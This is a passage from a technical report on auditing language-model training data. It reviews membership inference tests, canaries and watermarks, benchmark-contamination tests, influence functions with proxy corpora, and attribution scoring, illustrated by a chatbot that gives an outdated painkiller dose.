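Early papers reported AUCs between about 0.7 and 0.9 on large language models. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its training corpus, the Pile, includes a held-out portion from the same sources, so the two sets of texts should differ only in whether the models trained on them. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, with computer code as the main exception. The AUCs for the largest model across the whole Pile were 0.513 for the loss, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the reference comparison.

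Duan and colleagues then replaced the held-out Wikipedia passages with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference comparison and from 0.516 to 0.680 for the loss. The model and the source of the training texts were unchanged. The scores rose because the new articles contained names and events that were not in the training data, which made them easier to distinguish from the training texts.

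Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and tried to tell training texts from unseen texts without using the model. One popular dataset, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as training texts and pages from 2023 onwards as unseen texts. A program that only looked for dates in each page detected 52.3% of the training texts at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published attack on a real model had detected 43.2%. A classifier that learned which words were typical of each group detected 94.7%. On all eight datasets they tested, a "blind" classifier of this kind beat the best published result, though sometimes only narrowly.

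Choosing texts from a narrower period reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of the eight datasets compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a piece of formatting code from a conference with a March deadline. At a 1% false-positive rate, the blind classifier detected 2.7% of the training texts and the best attack detected 2.5%.

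The published attacks may have detected some trace of training, but no one could tell from these datasets. An auditor can easily run the same check by training a simple classifier to separate the candidate texts from the comparison texts without querying the model. With leaflets, the classifier would almost certainly succeed, because the ones issued after the withdrawal state a different dose.

### What better tests achieve

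Weak methods could have caused the poor results on matched texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues therefore scaled up the likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest methods known, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). In this attack, the attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of the models have trained on any given text. The attacker then checks whether the audited model's loss on that text is more like the losses of the models that trained on it or of those that did not. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

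The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in a typical way, with one pass through a dataset scaled to the model's size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the training data made the attack more effective, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

The same experiment shows that a membership test can find texts that a model will not recite. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data for the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were training data, and even the easiest of them to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once. The other 287 were false alarms, even though these were the attack's top-ranked texts and the researchers had the training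 recipe, the pool of data and 128 reference models, none of which an outside auditor is likely to have.

Newer work uses larger models and stricter comparisons. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched texts from the training data of the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, with unseen texts of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and date. A blind classifier then scored at chance. Of 18 methods, the best two averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, is also among the oldest and simplest. Short, purpose-written maths problems were much easier to detect, with the better methods averaging 0.88 on questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths. Repetition in training didn't explain the difference, and mathematical text from the web was about as hard to detect as other web text. Benchmark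 makers may therefore be better able than novelists to show that their text was used, depending on the format of the questions.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the counterfactual in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training of OLMo 2 1B from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but replaced the data at 0.2% of the positions with their own documents. They had first arranged these documents in 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and chosen one from each pair at random to insert. The official model, which had trained on the original data at those positions, served as the reference.

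On average, a single exposure left a clear trace. In the main group of 4,832 pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85.4% of the time. But the gain from training was small compared with how much documents' probabilities vary for other reasons. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with a reference model that no real auditor could obtain. No score that works without a reference model detected more than 1.6%.

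The detection rate rose to 8.8% when Banaei and colleagues allowed for the noise in each document's score, and to 31.4% when they also set a separate threshold for each kind of document, which requires unseen documents of the same kind. Repetition helped more, raising the detection rate for scientific papers from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, though each figure for repeated papers is based on only about a hundred pairs. After the full official post-training that turned the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. These results all come from one small model and one stage of training. Still, a leaflet that hundreds of websites have copied is a better target than most texts, if several copies remained after the developer removed duplicates.

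### When most flagged texts are false alarms

The problem of false alarms that affected the missing-word test remains even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 candidate texts, of which 5% were in the training data. A test with a 10% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 50 of the 500 training texts and 95 of the 9,500 others. Only 50 of the 145 flagged texts, about 34%, were in the training data. In general, if a share s of the candidates were in the data, and the test has detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

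share of flagged texts that were in the data = s·d / (s·d + (1 − s)·f)

The table applies this to three detection rates, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. Banaei and colleagues measured the first rate for documents inserted once and the last for papers inserted eight times.

| Detection rate | 1% of candidates in the data | 5% in the data | 50% in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
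| 10% | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| 79% | 44% | 81% | 99% |

The auditor's prior knowledge matters as much as the test. If the developer is known to have used a particular collection of medical leaflets, the right-hand column is a reasonable guide. The left-hand column is probably closer for an auditor who tests every leaflet on the web, hoping to find some that were used.

### The unknown false-positive rate

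The researchers in these experiments could measure a false-positive rate because they knew what the models had trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider can't, and that membership inference is therefore unfit to prove the use of a text in court. The rate that matters is

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags x, over training runs that did not include x

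To estimate it, someone would have to retrain the developer's model many times without the leaflet, but an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the details of the training procedure.

People usually run the test on other texts that the existing model cannot have seen, and count how many it flags. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that this does not measure how often the test would wrongly flag the text in question. Suppose that half of all training runs without the leaflet would, by chance, produce a model that predicts it well. A test that flags well-predicted texts would then wrongly flag the leaflet in half of those runs. Testing the existing model on a thousand other leaflets might reveal no problem, because the effect is specific to this one. If the other leaflets are newer, the comparison also has the flaw that Das and colleagues exposed.

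Restricting the test to texts from just before and just after the model's cut-off date makes the two groups more alike, but the results then don't apply to older texts. Published cut-off dates are also often imprecise, and the developer may have last collected from the source a year before that date, in which case none of the tested texts was in the training data.

A third approach compares the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a good counterexample, in which J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version than to the Leo Osborne version, because publication led many other web pages to mention Harry Potter, while the name in the unpublished draft did not spread.

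Near-copies also cause errors. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined an auditor presenting such evidence to a judge, and found that the attacks often flag unseen records that closely resemble a training record. A developer could discredit the auditor by demonstrating this in court. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models. When they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests usually classified the text as unseen. The two results are compatible because a random token disrupts a text more than a natural variation does. If a leaflet went through several editions, either error could lead the auditor to identify the wrong edition.

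The argument holds for ordinary texts that nobody prepared for testing, but it is less absolute than it sounds because verbatim extraction has a similar gap. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept a long recited passage as proof, although nobody has sampled models trained without that passage either. The chance of reciting thousands of words by accident is so small that a crude estimate is enough, whereas a membership test depends on distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 10% one. Such a test can still help an auditor decide which texts to investigate or which records to request from the developer.

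### Randomness that someone controls

Some tests avoid the objection because their false-positive rate follows from a random choice that someone made before training. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the general form. The owner of a text draws a string x at random from a set of N possible strings and publishes it with the text, for example as a nine-digit reference number. Later, someone ranks all N strings by how probable the model finds them, and flags x if it is among the top k. Then

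false-positive rate ≤ k/N

The proof is short. If the model never trained on x, its preferences have nothing to do with the draw. However odd those preferences are, only k strings can occupy the top k places, so the chance of having drawn one of them is at most k/N. The auditor needs to know nothing about the rest of the training data. If the true number ranks in the top 1% of all possible numbers, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. (For a large set, ranking x against a random sample of the alternatives is enough to estimate its place.)

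A string planted for this purpose is called a canary. It should be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere, and it can be placed in a web page's code where human readers won't see it. A developer that strips hidden text from its data will remove the canary too. A canary that appeared only once in the training data may also affect the model too little to rank highly. The bound limits the risk of falsely accusing the developer but does not guarantee that the owner will detect anything.

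Watermarking spreads the random choice through the wording of a text. In the version that Zhang, Das and colleagues describe, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner publishes a text that favours the green ones. If a model's output contains far more green words than chance would explain, the model probably trained on the watermarked text. They cite work in which this succeeded when 5% of the training text was watermarked, but no single publisher could supply that share of a pre-training corpus.

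*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a test that a text's owner can prepare before publication. The owner has a language model rephrase each document several times, each time with a different watermark key, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. A paired test later checks whether the model being tested assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones. The test detected benchmarks that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of the tokens.

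Benchmark makers can use the order of their questions. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that the order of the questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. The auditor computes the probability of the whole file in the published order and in m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order,

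p-value = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which occurs when the published order scores higher than every shuffle. A smaller p-value requires more shuffles and so more queries. Oren and colleagues reduce the number of queries needed by cutting the file into pieces, comparing the published order with shuffles within each piece, and combining the results. They planted benchmarks in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model and could detect files of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times. They also applied the test to five public models and found little evidence of contamination.

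The test uses token probabilities, so this report classes it as grey-box, despite the paper's title. It is invalid if the questions are ordered from easy to hard or by date, because a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. It also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training. OpenAI's SWE-bench audit, by contrast, looked for the content of individual tasks.

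The order of the training data can serve the same purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who suspects that someone else's product is a modified copy of its model. Models tend to memorize later training examples better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled its data at random, the probability that an independently trained model assigns to each example should be unrelated to the example's position in the developer's training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases.

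The effect on each example can be very small. In the run by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted late were only slightly more probable than documents inserted early, because the training steps shrank towards the end and nearly cancelled the advantage of late insertion. The test works because the developer can average over a very large number of examples. For the pharmacy's chatbot, it could show that the underlying model derives from an open one whose training data anyone can read. It would not show that the leaflet was in that data, but the auditor could then search the data for it.

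| Test | Who must have prepared what | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | The text's owner drew a random string before publication and recorded the alternatives | The model trained on a page that carried the string |
| Watermarked rephrasings | The owner published one randomly keyed version and kept the others private | The model trained on the published version |
| Question order | The benchmark maker published the questions in random order | The model trained on the file with its order intact |
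| Training order | The developer shuffled its own data and kept a record of the order | The model derives from that developer's training run |

Nobody did any of this for the old leaflet. A regulator could start now by adding a random string to every leaflet it publishes, but it could test only models trained afterwards.

### Testing a whole collection

A publisher or a regulator may care less about one document than about a collection, and that is a much easier question. The traces in single documents are faint, but they mostly point the same way, so averaging over documents brings them out. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times as large as its spread. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at a 5% false-positive rate, a test needs about

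n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

pairs, or 13 in whole numbers, where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve for 5% and 80%. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, the number was 14. When the reference was the published checkpoint from before mid-training, a more realistic choice, it was 87.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a method. The owner supplies the suspect collection and a second collection from the same source that the developer cannot have seen. A program computes many membership scores for every text and uses part of each collection to learn which scores help separate the two. It then tests on the remaining texts whether those scores indicate membership more strongly for the suspect collection. On subsets of the Pile, the method distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below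 0.1 and no false positives.

The weak point is the requirement that the comparison text come "from the same source". Pile researchers have a true held-out set, but an author has only drafts or later work, and the Harry Potter objection applies to both. A larger collection doesn't fix this, because averaging removes random noise but not systematic differences. Banaei and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data. Compared with question-and-answer posts, the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Inserting other papers had made the model better at scientific papers in general. This improvement on unseen papers was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper.

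An auditor who compared 300 old leaflets with 300 new ones would have the same problem. A small p-value might mean only that the developer had trained on plenty of medical text from before the withdrawal. That could well be worth knowing, but it is not evidence that the 300 leaflets were in the training data.

### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied a membership test to commercial models through their API in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. They tested whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming manuals. They had legal copies of 34 titles. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, founded O'Reilly Media.

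DE-COP is a method for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, and it needs no token probabilities. The model receives a passage from a book along with three paraphrases and must pick out the original. A model that knows nothing about the passage should be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers compared success rates on books published before and after the models' training cut-off, and expressed the difference as an AUC.

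The AUC for paywalled text was 0.82 with GPT-4o and 0.54 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For passages the publisher makes freely available, it was 0.64 with both models. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books.

The test compares older books with newer ones, so it is open to the objection about dates. Das and colleagues expected the dataset published with DE-COP to have this flaw, and Zhang, Das and colleagues list DE-COP among the methods whose false-positive rates are estimated from later texts. Newer programming manuals cover newer software, and a model that knows a subject well may be better at telling the author's wording from a paraphrase even if it was not trained on the book. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to control for this with GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cut-off date, which scored near 0.5. That result rules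 out any effect of dates that would help every model equally, but not one that only a more capable model can exploit.

The AUCs are also imprecise because they come from only 34 books split into two groups. As with recited text, a positive result doesn't show where the developer got the passages. The gap between 0.82 and 0.54 is large enough to justify asking OpenAI for its records, but it doesn't establish that any particular book was in the training data.

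## Can a public corpus stand in for the missing training data?

Recitation and membership tests need a candidate text, which the auditor of the pharmacy chatbot still has to find. The auditor can search a proxy corpus, which is readable text that stands in for the undisclosed training data, and rank its documents by how strongly each would push the model towards the wrong dose. Researchers often compute this ranking with influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s that needs white-box access.

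### From two gradients to a score

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a document z on a behaviour z′ as

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z′ is the behaviour written out as text, such as a question about the painkiller followed by the chatbot's answer. L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the loss on the answer at the model's final weights, a list with one number per weight, and ∇L(z) is the same list for the candidate document. H is the curvature matrix, also called the Hessian, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number.

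Without H, the auditor multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds the results. A large positive total means that a training step on the document would also make the answer more probable, while a total near zero means that the step would barely change that probability.

H accounts for the rest of the training data. It is the average of the loss's second derivatives over all training documents, and it measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move in a given direction. Removing one leaflet would hardly move the weights in a steep direction, because the other documents hold them in place, but it would move them further in a flat one. The inverse of H therefore discounts steep directions. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the same agreement between the gradients counts for a quarter as much in the steeper one. Apart from a constant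 factor, the corrected score estimates how much the loss on the answer would rise if the developer removed the document and retrained.

An auditor without the corpus can't compute the curvature H exactly, because it is an average over the missing documents. The auditor has to estimate H from the proxy corpus, as well as take candidate documents from it.

The estimate is unreliable even for a developer with all the data. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the formula assumes training ended at a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. They add that the standard mathematical corrections shift the score away from the effect of removing a document.

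For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out. K-FAC, for example, builds an approximation layer by layer from much smaller matrices. Another approach compresses the gradients with a matrix P, which turns a list of billions of numbers into a list of perhaps a few thousand:

influence(z, z′) ≈ (P∇L(z′))ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L(z))

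The auditor can process the corpus once, store the compressed gradients, and compare every new answer with them. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) made this practical for an 8-billion-weight model in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, using a method called LoGra. The gradient of a network layer is a sum of products of two shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the error signals that return from its output. LoGra compresses both lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. Choe and colleagues estimate that an older method, EK-FAC, would need 11,300 hours on one high-end processor to compare 256 answers with a billion tokens of text. At the speeds they report for LoGra, one pass over the corpus takes about 59 hours and the comparison takes less than two.

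Influence functions are rather poor at finding the training sentences behind a fact, even with the right corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a given property, and kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then measured what share of the ten top-ranked sentences carried the property. For one grammatical pattern, the share was as high as 86%. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the best figures were 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, for example Paris but not France. The models were small and each was trained once, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the auditor of the chatbot should expect many top-ranked texts to name the painkiller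 without the dose.

Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The auditor could likewise subtract the score for the same answer with the current dose. The scores of texts that make any answer about the painkiller more probable would then largely cancel out.

### What a top rank means

For simplicity, we ignore curvature and assume that the model has only two weights and that the gradient of the wrong answer is (1, 0). The developer trained the model on the old leaflet, text A. Text B is a paraphrase on a website that the developer never collected, and text C is a general article about painkillers.

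| Text | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, the old leaflet | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| B, a paraphrase never trained on | (0.8, 0.3) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.8 |
| C, an article on the same topic | (0.3, 0.9) | 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.3 |

If the proxy corpus lacks A, B ranks first, even though B had no influence on the model because the developer never trained on it. B still gets a score because the formula works for any text whose gradient the auditor can compute. The score estimates what would change if the developer removed A from the training data or added B to it. A top rank therefore identifies the kind of text that would push the model towards the wrong dose, but the top-ranked text may not have caused the error.

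Adding A to the proxy corpus doesn't solve the problem, because you can't tell from scores of 0.9 and 0.8 that the developer used one text and not the other. The order can even reverse. Once a model has learned a text thoroughly, its loss and gradient on that text are close to zero, so a memorised source can score lower than an unseen paraphrase. Many methods divide each gradient by its length, which reduces this problem but makes A and B harder to tell apart. In the example, their scores become 0.99 and 0.94.

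### Llama 3 and a billion tokens of web text

Choe and colleagues used a proxy corpus when they applied LoGra to Llama 3 8B Instruct, because Meta has not released the model's 15 trillion training tokens. They scored a random sample of one billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages gathered in the same way as GPT-2's training data. They chose it because its text is better than that of most public training sets and still varied, and because they expected it to overlap heavily with the training data of all three models they studied. Published descriptions of the data support that expectation for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, but Choe and colleagues only assume that Meta included most of OpenWebText in Llama 3's training data. Even if Meta used every page in the sample, the sample would make up only one fifteen-thousandth of that data.

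Many of the results looked sensible. When Llama 3 wrote about a product for manipulating dreams, the top-ranked text was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. But a sensible match is not evidence that the model trained on the text. Mismatches were most common for Pythia, whose training data are known to include a later version of OpenWebText. Llama 3 had some of the best-looking matches, although the overlap with its training data was a guess. Choe and colleagues suggest that Pythia's output was often too incoherent to trace, that the sample may have lacked relevant text, and that gradients may reflect features people don't notice. They checked LoGra's accuracy by retraining, but only on much smaller models.

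*GraSS* (2025) uses the same substitute. It speeds up the compression and scores a billion tokens of OpenWebText against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, noting that the model's pre-training data was unavailable. After removing outliers such as error messages, the researchers picked the most relevant texts from the top ten, so the published example is a favourable one. It matches a reply to the prompt "To improve data privacy" with a passage about jailed journalists that also mentions the privacy policies of news websites. The connection is loose, and nobody outside Meta can check whether the model trained on the passage.

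### When the real corpus is public

Auditors of fully open models don't need a proxy corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this data comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from pre-training, mid-training and post-training.

The tool finds the longest runs of words in a reply that occur verbatim in the data. It keeps those that are long and contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, the search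 took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

A match proves that the words were in the training data and shows in which document and at which stage. It doesn't prove that the document influenced the output, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users against assuming so. LoGra on a proxy corpus, by contrast, estimates the effect of texts on the output, but those texts may never have been in the training data.

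Exact matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15, because each new name breaks the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A dose is as short as a decision, so the tool might find the source of the sentences around the dose but nothing useful about the number.

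OLMoTrace works for any model whose developer holds the full training data. A developer that won't release its corpus could therefore run such a search for an auditor, who would see only the matching documents.

### Telling a source from its look-alikes

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether ranking methods can distinguish the document that contains an answer from similar documents that don't. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then further trained nine open-weight models on the articles. They asked those nine models questions about the articles and had each ranking method search the whole collection using the model's reply.

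The collection also contains altered versions of each article. Paraphrases keep the facts and count as correct sources. "Anti-documents" keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. In the painkiller example, an anti-document would be the old leaflet without its dosing instructions. A method that matches documents only by topic would rank it near the top.

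Li and colleagues compared eleven text-search methods with two of their own. The first, SteerFuse, combines text search with a signal from inside the model: it averages the model's activations over each document and compares the result with the output-layer weights for the words of the answer. The second, ScoringModel, is a small network trained on replies with known sources, with anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. The table gives the percentage of replies for which a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

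| How the question was put | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The text-search figures are higher than an auditor should expect, because Li and colleagues chose the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and type of question, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which to pick. ScoringModel was trained on replies for 80% of the articles and tested on the remaining 20%, but an auditor of a closed corpus has no replies with known sources to train it on. With an open-weight model, the auditor could create some by training a copy on invented documents, as Li and colleagues did.

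The task was also easier than searching a proxy corpus, because a correct source was always among the candidates. Even so, the best method left it out of the top ten for more than four in five indirect questions. The benchmark doesn't measure influence, because each model trained on several versions of an article, apparently including the anti-documents, and nobody retrained it without one of them to see what changed. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the reply, not as proof that it caused the reply.

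### Unlearning the answer

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with an output and train two copies of the model for a few steps each, one to make the output more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then measure the loss of every candidate text under both copies and rank the texts by the size of the difference. The method assumes that if a text influenced the output, training on the output will also affect the model's predictions for the text.

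An auditor needs a set of candidate texts, the model's weights and the ability to change those weights, but doesn't have to compute a gradient for each candidate when ranking. A fine-tuning API that also returns token probabilities might support the half of the procedure that makes the output more probable, though in the experiments that half was much less effective than the other half.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models trained on known data. One training step on the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages changed the probability of the output by 78% on average, compared with 57% for passages chosen by keyword search and 9% for random ones. For four outputs of the other model, which they had trained on literary texts, they also removed the top-ranked passages and retrained from scratch. This raised the loss on those outputs more than removing passages chosen by other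 methods did.

With a proxy corpus, though, the method has the same weakness as an influence function. For small training steps, the change in a candidate's loss is again a product of the two gradients with a curvature correction, so paraphrase B would still rank well above article C. The ranking also ignores the direction of the change, so the auditor has to check separately whether a top-ranked text pushes the model toward the wrong dose or away from it.

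### Putting the candidate text in the prompt

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, propose a method that requires only black-box access. They ask a model the same question with and without passages from a dataset in the prompt. They argue that if the model learned from that dataset, adding the passages should barely change the answer. They compared six datasets on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, using GPT-4 and three open models. BoolQ's own passages scored by far the highest for every model.

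That is weak evidence about training, because the BoolQ passages were written to go with the questions and would be the most relevant whatever the models had trained on. The datasets were proxies, and Fotouhi and colleagues leave a test against known training data to future work. They also interpret their results inconsistently. They concluded that the dataset had contributed a lot to Bloomz's output because the passages changed its answers considerably, but when the passages barely changed GPT-4's answers, they concluded that GPT-4 had already seen similar data.

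The method would fail for the chatbot. It already recommends the old dose, so adding a leaflet with that dose to the prompt would probably leave its answer unchanged, wherever it had learned the dose.

### Checking a ranking from a proxy corpus

The easiest check is to repeat the ranking with several proxy corpora, such as a general web crawl, a collection of patient leaflets and an archive of health forums. The top texts will differ, but if nearly all of them state the old dose as an instruction to patients, the conclusion about the kind of text doesn't depend on the choice of corpus. If the top texts are leaflets in one corpus and unrelated pages with long lists of numbers in another, the auditor has learned little about the source of the dose. Even when the results match, the source could still be something all the corpora lack, such as a private set of fine-tuning answers.

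Decoy documents test the ranking more directly. After the model's release, the auditor can write new paraphrases of the leaflet, which the model can't have trained on, and mix them into the proxy corpus. If they rank as high as the real leaflets, a high rank is not evidence that a document was in the training data. Anti-documents test whether the score depends on the dose. A copy of the leaflet with the current dose in place of the old one should rank much lower. If it stays near the top, the score is responding to the topic or the layout instead.

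An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also train a copy on the top-ranked texts and see whether the behaviour changes. The auditor could measure the probability of the old dose across many phrasings of the question. This check needs a control group of other texts, because almost any training changes a model a little. In the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, one step on ten random passages changed the probability of the output by about 9% in the Wikipedia model but by 50% in the one trained on literary texts. Anti-documents make a stricter control, since they match the leaflets in everything but the dose. If the chatbot already gives the old dose almost every time, the probability can barely rise, so the auditor should use questions that the chatbot answers less consistently.

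A clear rise compared with the controls shows that the texts can push this model towards the old dose, but not that they did so in the original training. Paraphrase B would pass the test as easily as leaflet A. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) has the same limit. It selects public texts that can train a model almost as good as a released one, but notes that they may not be the original data. Fine-tuning on a few hundred texts also has a much stronger effect than including them among billions of others.

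If the top-ranked leaflets change the dose no more than the controls do, the ranking was probably wrong, or the leaflets affect the dose only in larger numbers or together with other texts.

The auditor can still use the ranking to choose texts for the recitation and membership tests. Even without proof of membership, the developer can use the ranking to search its own corpus for similar texts.

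## Can another model stand in for one the auditor cannot open?

Ranking a proxy corpus by influence requires gradients, and an API doesn't return any. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a closed model, the auditor has to compute the gradients on a proxy model that the auditor can open or train. The auditor then ranks the candidate texts by their influence on the proxy's probability of giving the chatbot's wrong answer. The ranking is useful only if the two models learn similar things from the same texts.

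### The linear datamodeling score

To test an attribution method, researchers retrain the target model many times on random subsets of its training data and record what each retrained model does. The method gives every training text a score, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores in that subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares these predictions with the results:

LDS = rank correlation between the summed scores and the retrained models' outputs, across all subsets

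It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the results, and −1 if the order is reversed.

Suppose the training data consist of four texts, and a method scores each for its effect on the wrong dose: the old leaflet (0.9), a forum post (0.5), a recipe (0.1) and the current leaflet (−0.4). Someone then retrains the model on three pairs of texts.

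| Subset | Summed score | Predicted rank | Probability of the old dose after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old leaflet, forum post | 1.4 | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Forum post, recipe | 0.6 | 2 | 15% | 3 |
| Old leaflet, current leaflet | 0.5 | 3 | 22% | 2 |

The differences d between predicted and actual rank are 0, 1 and 1. With m subsets and no ties,

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5

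Three subsets are too few for a real test, because random predictions would put them in the right order one time in six. Researchers use dozens and average the result over many outputs.

Researchers grade a proxy model by comparing its attribution scores with the target model's outputs after retraining. An outside auditor can't do this for a closed model because they can't retrain it, so they have to rely on experiments with models small enough to retrain.

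### Five kinds of limited access

Zhang, Deng and colleagues ran such experiments for their study of limited access. They distinguish five situations by what the attributor knows about the target, especially its architecture (the types of layers in the network and how they connect).

| What the attributor has | Example | Substitute for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family and query access | GPT-3 | A proxy from the same family, optionally trained to match the target's outputs |
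| Architecture family only | A model described in a blog post but not released | A proxy from the same family |
| Query access only | Suno's music generator | A proxy with a guessed architecture, optionally trained to match the target's outputs |
| Neither | A bank's internal risk model | A proxy with a guessed architecture |
| Full configuration, but no trained model | A large model before training | An untrained model, or the public model that the developer will fine-tune |

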